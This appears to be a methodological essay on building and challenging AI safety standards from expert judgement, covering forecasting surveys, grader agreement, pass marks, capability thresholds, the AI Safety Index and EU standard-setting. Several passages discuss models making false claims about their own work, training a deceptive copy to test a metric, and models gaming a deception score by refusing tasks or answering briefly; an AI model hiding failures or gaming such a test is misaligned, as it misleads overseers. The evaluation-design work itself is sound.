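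Two experts could both answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every member chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect none to choose it, which also gives an average share of 23%.

Readers pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report within weeks. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. The later survey handled a similar question better by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer of 80% is a probability, though it is the probability of a panel vote and not of artificial general intelligence itself.

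An organisation that specialises in forecasting made the original error, so less experienced organisers are likely to make it too. The agency should print the exact question next to every number it publishes. Otherwise, if it asks the twelve experts "What share of testers will call this model deceptive?", readers could mistake the answer for the chance that the model is deceptive.

### Whether accuracy helps with long-run risk

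In the tournament, the people who forecast AI's test scores well did not share a view about catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, the accuracy scores may be too noisy to reveal a modest relationship. But for now, a good record of forecasting this year's benchmarks is a poor reason to prefer someone's estimate for the end of the century, and the same caution applies to good scores on seed questions.

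The laboratory survey found only a slightly stronger link. Its participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3% for all 77 forecasters and 0.18% for the 15 who had predicted the trial best, a small difference compared with the disagreement within both groups. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

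Experts may also be poor at predicting how much new evidence will change their minds. In the earlier study of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team of virologists. AI then matched the team, but the median in the laboratory survey, which began after that result, was again 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of the outbreak, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, an agency that plans to tighten its rules when a model passes some test shouldn't assume that its experts will then be as worried as they predicted.

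### Why no single correction factor works

A reader who knows that experts have been wrong in the past may want to adjust their next forecast. These are the numbers by which each forecast would have needed to be multiplied to match the result:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | 2.4 or more |
| Novices finishing laboratory tasks with language models | 27% | 5.2% | 0.19 |
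| Developers' time with AI, as a share of time without | 0.62 | 1.19 | 1.9 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If a regulator had raised expert forecasts of AI performance because of the results on the tournament's benchmark questions, the forecasts for the laboratory and developer trials would have become less accurate. Lowering expert forecasts because of those two trials would have led the regulator to the wrong expectation for the programming benchmark.

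Separate corrections for test scores and practical effects would not show whether to raise or lower the MIT study's estimates of catastrophe, which depend both on what AI will be able to do and on what people will manage to do with it. The correction for test scores has decent support, since forecasts were too low in several separate studies, although early answers make the error look more common than it is. The correction for practical effects rests on two trials, neither large enough to measure an effect precisely, and on climate technologies that have little to do with AI. The developer trial may already be out of date.

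After seeing that about 5% of novices with language models had succeeded, the forecasters in the laboratory survey revised their expectations, predicting 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These forecasts may be sensible, or the forecasters may have overreacted to a single result from models that are now well behind the best. Repeating the trial with current models would help show which.

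## Testing a safety score or threshold built from expert judgement

The agency can test its metric without waiting years for a forecasting record. The twelve experts' draft has three parts: a checklist of situations to try on each model, graders who mark every test conversation as deceptive or honest, and a pass mark. Any of these could be wrong while the others are fine, so it's worth testing each one separately before a government office relies on the result.

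### Whether each item belongs on the checklist

Content validity is how well the items in a test cover what the test is supposed to measure. In 1975 the industrial psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to put a number on experts' support for an item. Each expert calls the item "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary". If n_e of N experts choose "essential":

content validity ratio = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

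The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If nine of the twelve do, it is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5.

Under the 75% rule that many Delphi studies use, a panel of twelve experts can keep an item with nine votes, but Lawshe's method requires ten. That minimum, a content validity ratio of 0.67, comes from *Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014), which recalculated how many votes an item needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If every expert tossed a coin, an item would get nine or more votes 7.3% of the time, above the usual 5% limit, and ten or more only 1.9% of the time. With forty draft items, coin tossing would put about three on the checklist on average under a nine-vote rule and fewer than one under a ten-vote rule.

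In a panel of forty, Lawshe's test becomes easier to pass than the 75% rule, because it takes 26 votes (65%) to rule out chance but 30 to reach 75%. One rule checks whether support for an item is more than luck and the other whether it is broad, so passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. Since omitting a test could let a deceptive model through, the agency might keep its nine-vote items on trial for a year to see whether they detect any problems.

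A high ratio is still weak evidence that an item is good. "Does the model apologise when a user catches it out?" might get all twelve votes and provide very little information about deception. Experts' votes aren't independent random choices, because they have read the same papers, and if they share a mistake, the ratio can be a perfect 1. The calculation also counts "useful" and "not necessary" votes the same way, and it can't be applied to a failure that nobody thought of.

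### Whether two graders give the same answer

Suppose two graders read the same 100 test conversations:

| | Grader B: deceptive | Grader B: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: deceptive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Grader A: honest | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, but two people who each flagged 10% of conversations at random would agree on 82 (both saying "deceptive" for one and "honest" for 81). Kappa, which Shekelle and colleagues used to compare their panels of doctors, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

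kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

If each grader had called half the conversations deceptive and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would have been 0.76. Some statisticians dislike kappa because equally careful graders get a lower value when the thing they are looking for is rare. The agency can avoid this dispute by publishing the four counts, which show that 16 conversations were flagged by at least one grader and only four by both.

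Both graders nevertheless score the model as 10% deceptive. Graders can also agree on most conversations but give different scores. If grader A flags two of 100 conversations and grader B flags the same two plus five others, they agree on 95% of the conversations, but A scores the model at 2% and B at 7%. With a pass mark of 5%, the model passes if A grades it and fails if B does.

Grading errors matter most when deception is rare. If a model deceives users in 5 of 10,000 conversations and graders wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones, they will raise about 100 false alarms and find at most five real cases. The score would then mostly measure the graders' mistakes. A second person should therefore check every flagged conversation against the model's logs, which is possible because, under the agency's definition, a claim is deceptive only if the logs contradict it.

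### What disagreement among clinicians does to a score

Many judgements about AI can't be checked against a log. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Clinicians also rated the model's responses as desirable or undesirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

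How good 75% agreement is depends on how many responses the clinicians approved. If two clinicians each approved half of the responses, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. If each approved 80%, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the same 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22.

Random disagreement between clinicians makes real differences between chatbots look smaller than they are. In a simple model where every response has a right verdict and each clinician independently reaches it with the same probability, agreement of about 75% means that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. A flawless chatbot would then score only 85% when graded by a single clinician, and an improvement from 27% to 92% in truly good responses would look like one from 34% to 79%.

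The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses following OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% for those about suicide. Automated graders produced these scores, so the 92% doesn't measure how many responses clinicians would approve. When clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. That is a smaller improvement than the 65% to 80% in OpenAI's headline, but the comparisons used different earlier models. The clinicians' figure is the better guide to whether professionals would approve of the responses.

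These test scores don't measure how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it favours the newer model in a comparison, because a model with different weak spots would do better on the old model's failures even if it was no better overall.

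The reason the clinicians disagree also matters. If they disagree because each sometimes makes mistakes, a majority vote helps. With three clinicians who are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a psychiatrist and a therapist may disagree because they have different ideas of good care, and a vote would then hide that difference.

The agency could ask its graders to explain their split verdicts, and it could report a range instead of a single score. If the graders all call 6% of conversations deceptive and are split on another 5%, the result is "6% to 11%". If the pass mark is 8%, the agency can't tell from this result whether the model passes, and it should say so.

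### Whether the score tracks deception and predicts harm

A score that graders agree on also needs construct validity, meaning it measures the quality it's named after. AI tests often give little reason to think they have it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About half tried to measure an abstract quality, such as harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define what they are measuring, separate it from other abilities, choose representative tasks and explain why the result supports their claims.

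The agency's definition doesn't quite fit the word "deception". A model that misreads its own logs and reports the wrong total is deceptive under it, though most people would call that a mistake. A model that opens a complaint file for a moment and then says it "looked into" the complaint may mislead the user without contradicting any log. "False claims about the model's own work" would be a more accurate name for the metric.

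A good way to test the metric is to use it on a model known to be deceptive. Researchers could train one copy of a model to hide failed steps, leave another unchanged, and give both to graders who don't know which is which. If the scores are about the same, the metric is useless. If they're far apart, it can detect at least that kind of deception.

The agency should also look for easy ways to get a good score. A model that refuses every task makes no false claims about its work. One that gives very short answers could score better than a more honest model that gives longer ones, simply because it makes fewer claims. Reporting false claims per hundred claims, alongside the share of tasks completed, would expose both problems.

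It is harder to test whether the score predicts what happens in government offices. Suppose the agency compares eight models' test scores with the rate of false claims that auditors later find in ordinary use, and gets a correlation of 0.6. The 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.92, which is consistent with either no relationship or a very close one.

Offices also use only the models that passed, and these have similar scores, which weakens any correlation between the scores and the auditors' findings. Testing a few models that narrowly failed in a supervised office trial would help. The agency could also compare individual checklist items with what the auditors find. If models that struggle with long tasks in the test also make false claims about long tasks in offices, that item is worth keeping even if the total score predicts little.

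### How experts set a pass mark

Education researchers have a standard procedure, the Angoff method, for turning experts' opinions into a pass mark. Each judge pictures a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each exam question correctly. The average of these probabilities is the judge's pass mark, and the panel's pass mark is the average across judges.

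Each of the agency's twelve experts would picture a model just good enough for government use and estimate how many of 100 conversations it would handle honestly in each test situation. An expert who estimates 99 for looking up a record, 96 for long tasks and 93 for tasks with a deadline has set a pass mark of 96%, the average of the three.

The pass mark would have been different with other experts. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary from one panel to another, is the standard deviation of the members' individual marks divided by the square root of their number. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, these are the results:

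| Panel members | Standard error | 95% interval around a mark of 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 points | 92.9% to 99.1% |
| 12 | 0.9 points | 94.1% to 97.9% |
| 24 | 0.6 points | 94.7% to 97.3% |
| 48 | 0.4 points | 95.1% to 96.9% |

The interval for a panel of twelve is wide relative to the amount of deception its mark allows. The mark allows deception in 4% of conversations, and a similar panel could easily have allowed 2% or 6%. The calculation doesn't account for errors that all such experts share. It should use only the marks that members set before any discussion.

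The method works better for people than for AI. An experienced teacher has taught dozens of borderline students, but hardly anyone has experience with a borderline model. Models also fail in unexpected ways, and may handle a hard task honestly but invent the result of an easy one. Deciding what is "just good enough for government use" also partly means judging how much deception is tolerable.

Averaging is also a problem, because a model that always deceives users in one of the test's thirty situations and never in the others would score 96.7% and pass. The agency should set a minimum for each situation as well as for the total.

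The test also has to include enough conversations to tell whether a model meets the limit. In 300 conversations, a model that deceives users 5% of the time would still meet a 4% limit about a quarter of the time. Even if a model deceives nobody in those 300 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no deception. A panel should check whether anyone can run a test that long before it writes such a limit into a standard.

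### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies also use thresholds to decide when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how to choose these thresholds. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 responded to at least some of the 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

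The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They wanted panels of different stakeholders to set thresholds (1.08), rather than governments alone (−0.42) or companies alone (−1.43). They also agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21).

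The respondents were much less sure where the numbers should come from. Basing risk thresholds on expert opinion scored 0.63, almost the same as borrowing them from other industries (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59). Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. A strict rule against releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00. The survey therefore gives decent support for outside verification but almost no help to a panel that has to pick a number. It also had no question on whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are.

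They also report that people from companies were less willing than others to have a company notify a public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The difference may well be real, but the comparison seems to include only about 12 people from companies and 33 others, out of 166 experts. All five published averages for people from companies are multiples of 1/12, and all five for the others are multiples of 1/33. Perhaps the comparison left out anyone who skipped a statement.

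In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to replace AI companies' separate thresholds with a common minimum. They found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on the expected harm and OpenAI's on what a model can do, while Anthropic's latest policy has no threshold for them. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and an outsider would struggle to compare the two thresholds.

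Anterola and colleagues base their lowest common threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Developers would need stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero". The lower end of a confidence interval for that rate has to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. No model had completed the attack until 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, though an earlier report on Mythos had given 3 of 10.

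Unfortunately, that doesn't solve the problem. With the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once. For one success in ten attempts, it is 0.25%. The rule is thus the same as "at least one success", and what triggers it depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Model's true success rate | Chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts | In 30 attempts |
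|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |

Anterola and colleagues require evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, which stops anyone from adjusting it after seeing the results. But whoever picks that number in effect picks the threshold. If the lower end had to be above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts, so Mythos would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 wouldn't. Someone would then have to defend the 5%, which Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid by using zero. Triggering safeguards after a single success is defensible when the harm could be severe, provided everyone knows this is the rule.

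Expert judgement plays a larger part in their estimate of the harm. They start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year and add their own assumptions about how much a capable model would increase it. They conclude that a company would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what public release allows to keep the extra damage below $1 billion a year. The source for the $500 billion gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the extra damage rises in proportion, that range alone means the 1.5% could be anywhere from about 0.74% to 7.4%. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law about single incidents, not yearly totals.

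Anterola and colleagues call the inputs illustrative and want structured elicitation, incident data and audits to replace them. Their trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They didn't propose a number for biological weapons because they found too little evidence for one. More panels should feel free to withhold a number when the evidence is too thin.

### How the AI Safety Index turns seven opinions into a grade

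The Future of Life Institute published the fourth and latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Each of the seven reviewers grades only the areas they know, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each area, then averages the six results.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 (a C). OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the drop is weak evidence that it got worse. A C+ starts at 2.3, so if all seven reviewers had graded all six areas, three slightly higher marks out of 42 (a C+ instead of a C, for example) would have kept OpenAI's old grade. This edition also has a new reviewer and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is large enough to deserve attention.

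Readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If four reviewers graded an area and their marks had a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the average would be 0.35, about the difference between a C and a C+. Comparisons between companies are probably more reliable than this suggests, because a strict reviewer marks every company down. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each area without naming the reviewers, which would protect them almost as well and tell readers much more.

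The larger doubt is about what the index measures. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, and says the index is more useful for comparing how companies are governed. Openness also has a big influence on the scores. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places and the four that didn't took the bottom four, although Z.ai, in fifth place, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Safer companies may be more open, but a secretive company with good practices would also score badly, and the index can't distinguish it from a careless one.

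Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also concern the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Answering a survey is at least a form of openness. But a company could reject the statement and still be careful, so that indicator partly measures agreement with the institute's campaign. Reviewers may give it little weight, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

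Companies have objected too. Google DeepMind complained that an earlier edition, published in July 2025, didn't take all of its safety work into account. The Future of Life Institute accepts much of the criticism. It says that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes grading less consistent. But it designed the indicators around information that outsiders can get, and used the survey to let companies fill the gaps. It also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

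Those answers are reasonable, and they support using the index to compare what companies have published and promised, which few other sources do as thoroughly. A buyer who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its users needs a different test.

### A rubric nobody had tried and a framework six experts liked

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a narrower scoring system, only for the documents in which AI companies explain how they'll keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. The system has seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and transparency, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The paper suggests grading through a survey of ideally more than 20 experts, a Delphi study, or an audit with access to confidential information.

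Unlike the index, the rubric recommends against an overall grade. A framework might get an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. It would be clear, well organised and easy to follow but wouldn't keep anyone safe. On the index's scale, it would average 2.86, higher than any company's score in 2026. If somebody insists on a total, the rubric suggests multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and outside assurance. This framework would then score zero, because credibility and robustness are the two criteria for effectiveness. The agency faces the same choice with its checklist, and multiplying is better when one failure makes the other strengths irrelevant.

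The paper illustrates the rubric with invented frameworks, so it has no evidence on whether graders would agree. It warns that they might not, because terms like "robustness" are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. Two separate groups could have graded the few frameworks that companies had published by then, and a table like the one for the agency's graders would have shown how much the two groups disagreed.

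Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) did test their proposal in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their framework guides outside assessors through interviews with everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its AI system affects. The assessors then rate each stage of the system's development on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Their final verdict can also be that they didn't have enough access to judge. The AI Safety Index could borrow this option to distinguish secretive companies from careless ones.

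The researchers tried the framework on two real systems, interviewing four people about a tool that labelled business documents and seven about one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found real problems. For example, nobody had properly consulted the intended users of the document tool, and the company never deployed it. But that project had already ended, so this doesn't show that assessors would have spotted the problem in time. The researchers also applied the framework themselves. They didn't collect the systems' data or performance results, so they couldn't test the half of the ratings that concerns outcomes.

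They also interviewed six experts in auditing and governance, found through their own contacts and referrals. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a large car company, and one ran a non-profit. Each heard a ten-minute presentation and then said whether the framework seemed complete, usable and likely to work. Most were positive. One expert couldn't imagine any employer volunteering for an outside assessment, and three thought that assessors might make mistakes, for instance by judging the same evidence differently. This is useful early feedback, but the six were giving first impressions of a framework they had never used. The project also had funding connected to PwC, which sells assurance services, so the finding that the framework is needed calls for some caution.

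Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and want long-term studies that compare teams with and without the framework. Those would take years, but in the meantime two outside teams could independently assess the same system. If one team rated it "basic" and the other "industry-leading", that would be enough to show that the ratings weren't ready for use.

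## Challenging and revising a standard that a panel wrote

Suppose the agency publishes its checklist with a pass mark of 96%. A company whose model scored 95% complains that the mark is arbitrary, and a consumer group complains that it tolerates far too much deception. Neither can argue its case well from the standard alone, because it gives the twelve experts' conclusions but not how they reached them.

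### What a challenger can ask for

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Members' names, employers, funders and clients | Who gains from the standard, and which kinds of expert were missing |
| Every rating of every item | Items that passed or failed by one vote |
| The minority's reasons | Objections that nobody answered |
| Items the panel dropped or reworded | Failures that the test no longer looks for |
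| A second panel, run separately | How much depends on who sat on the first one |
| A trial of the metric | Whether the score tracks deception at all |
| An expiry date | When somebody has to look at the standard again |

Ratings are more useful alongside the membership list. Suppose an item that lets evaluators skip long conversations passes with nine votes out of twelve. If all three company employees voted for it, support among the other members is six out of nine, or 67%, which is below the 75% threshold. The agency should then explain why the item deserves to stay. But publishing votes by employer reveals individual votes when a group is unanimous, so members need to know before they vote that the results will be published this way.

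Publishing the minority's reasons takes almost no effort. If the lawyer alone opposes an item because it would make offices break the law by storing citizens' conversations, a vote of eleven to one is no evidence that the lawyer is wrong.

A second panel is expensive and easy to abuse. Suppose the average mark among all such experts is 96% and individual marks have a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example. Two panels of twelve could then differ by 2.4 points by chance alone. A single panel has about a 12% chance of setting a mark of 95% or lower, which would let the company's model pass. If the company could ask for five panels, it would have nearly an even chance of getting such a mark from at least one of them. The agency should therefore choose the second panel itself, run it once and average the two marks.

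The trial using the validity tests already described is the strongest request because it can show that the metric is wrong, whereas most of the others can only show that the panel worked badly. The agency should also set a deadline for answering challenges and have someone other than the twelve write the answers. The pass mark should stay in force while a challenge is pending, or every company that fails will have a reason to object.

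### Bodies with no formal route for outsiders

NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convenes a working group on tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Participants come from organisations that develop or run such tests in China, the EU, the UK and the US. They join by invitation, and NTI doesn't publish their names, according to its *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*. Under the Chatham House Rule, they may use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

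The group plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of tests and a template for reporting results, all voluntary. It won't certify models or decide whether companies may release them. People who work on such tests can write to NTI to join or share their work, but NTI sets out no procedure for objecting to the group's work and doesn't promise to answer critics. Without a membership list, readers also can't tell whether a recommendation has support from ten organisations or mostly from two.

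The International AI Safety Report is more open. The UK government publishes the names of the report's advisory panel members, who come from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It also publishes rules under which the report should explain where and why experts disagree. The report can note dissenting views if experts can't reach consensus, but the government's summary of the rules doesn't list this as a requirement. The summary also includes no way for outsiders to object. That matters less than it would for a standard, because the report reviews evidence without prescribing action.

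The international network of AI institutes moved from a list of principles to guidance within five months. Its members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, and in February they published what NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls a preliminary consensus. The full guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul with industry and civil society, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither announcement describes a way for outsiders to object, but they could do so indirectly, because the guidance builds on an American draft that NIST had released for public comment.

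The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which covers most of what the agency wants to know about deception. A company that cited the guidance against the agency's checklist, or an agency that cited it in support, would therefore be applying it beyond its scope. The network also leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritise. The French institute has since published advice on that, so the network returns to at least some of its open questions.

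### How CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up AI standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, including those that support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it automatically count as complying with the matching part of the law. The committee that drafts the AI Act standards, JTC 21, is large. Its November 2025 meeting had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries.

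The standards were due in August 2025, but by April CEN and CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two exceptional measures that their technical boards adopted that October. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to a Public Enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment and national standards bodies vote. Second, if that vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual second vote.

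Comments from the Enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. If a critic pointed out a real error, the standard could still be approved, and the error could keep its place in a text with legal effect until the committee revised it. CEN and CENELEC say that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication, but they give no date for finishing it. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the second vote is also one of the stages at which consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups with special status may comment, so skipping it removes one of their chances to do so.

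Leaders of several standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports their view that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The disputed drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary. The committee's chair then drew up a plan to implement them that took the objections into account, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

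A year later, there is little sign that the shortcut worked. The first of the requested standards, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. But its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft before the boards acted, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records a vote on formal approval, so the standard seems to have followed the normal route. The committee had hoped to send a draft on trustworthiness to Enquiry in January 2026 but did so in late May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its publication date as May 2027, although the boards had wanted the standards by the end of 2026. Without the measures, publication might have been even later.

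The process is also hard for outsiders to examine. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission who employed the committee's experts and requested the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it didn't hold this information. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission later argued that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

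The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The EU's top court had already ruled that the public has a right to see finished standards. It had not decided whether that right extends to minutes and lists of participants, according to the Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but asked for more transparency. The Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

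Once the Commission has cited a standard, only member states and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A company or consumer group would first have to persuade a government to object.

| Body or stage | Who can object | Does anyone owe an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| NTI working group | No stated procedure | No stated duty |
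| International AI Safety Report | Advisory panel members | The report can note their dissent |
| Network of AI institutes | No stated procedure | No stated duty |
| European draft at Enquiry | Anyone in a member country | Yes, but under the shortcut only in the next version |
| European standard after citation | Member states and the European Parliament | Yes, the Commission must decide |

### Testing the case for a closed panel

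People often use the same arguments to defend small panels and closed ones, though a panel's size doesn't determine how open it is. The agency's panel would be small and open if it published its members' names and answered comments. JTC 21 is large, yet outsiders can't find out who its experts work for.

Speed is a good reason for a small group to write the first draft. The committee received more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its risk management draft, and discussing each for fifteen minutes would take more than 100 hours. But a small group saves time overall only if outsiders would have raised few serious problems, since fixing a published standard takes longer than fixing a draft. The case for speed also depends on a firm deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were ready, and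 Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported a delay the following June. CEN and CENELEC couldn't have counted on that in October, but much of the urgency came from a deadline that lawmakers could move.

The Commission seems to think that standards can be developed faster without reducing participation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), in October 2026 it proposed a new law on standards that would cut the average development time from six years to four and strengthen the duty to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. Parliament and member states still have to consider the proposal, and the four-year figure is an estimate.

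Hazardous information can justify closed meetings, because nobody should publish instructions for making a pathogen just to show that a test is realistic. That argument doesn't apply to NTI's group, whose members may discuss only lawfully public information and may not share biological protocols or ways around a model's safeguards. A panel that does handle dangerous material can withhold it and still publish its reasoning. Canada's AI safety institute similarly recommends that evaluators state their aims and methods openly but keep sensitive datasets private. Naming a panel's members could occasionally put them at risk. An independent auditor could then check the list and publish a summary of their employers and interests.

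Candour is a better reason for NTI to keep its membership list unpublished. A tester who says their employer's published results are weak could get into trouble, and participants from rival countries may find it awkward even to be seen in the same group. But the Chatham House Rule already protects individual remarks. Withholding the list adds some protection in a small group, where people can guess who said what, but it also prevents anyone from checking who was there. NTI could publish the list when the work is finished, or at least give the number of members from companies, governments and non-profits.

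The last argument is that too few people know enough to take part. According to ETUC, the Commission blamed the delays in Europe largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Slides published by the Council of the EU describe a different problem, that many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. A small group of experienced drafters would help with that. If expertise is scarce, though, the group will probably have gaps too. It should therefore be especially keen to hear from outsiders, since an engineer who can't write a standard may still spot a test that no model could pass.

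### Capture, exclusion and borrowed authority

A company that helps write a standard may steer it towards what the company already does. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate AI standards in Europe. The Commission replied that industry has much of the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. A task group led by the trade union confederation carried out the survey.

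That is a fair reply to the claim that industry fills most of the seats, but it doesn't answer the main worry. An independent consultant may have corporate clients and doesn't have to declare them. A headcount also can't show who wrote the text, since someone paid to attend every meeting will usually have more influence than someone who comes twice a year. The task group's full results are on the internal platform, so outsiders can't check either point. People from non-profits, like people from companies, can also be hard to identify within national delegations. SaferAI's representatives, for example, attended the November meeting as part of their countries' delegations.

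A school of thought can capture a panel even if nobody is paid to promote it, and lists of employers and declarations of interest won't reveal this. The panel may reply that every field has to start from some assumptions. That's reasonable if the panel states them and publishes the strongest objection it received, so that readers can decide whether they share the assumptions.

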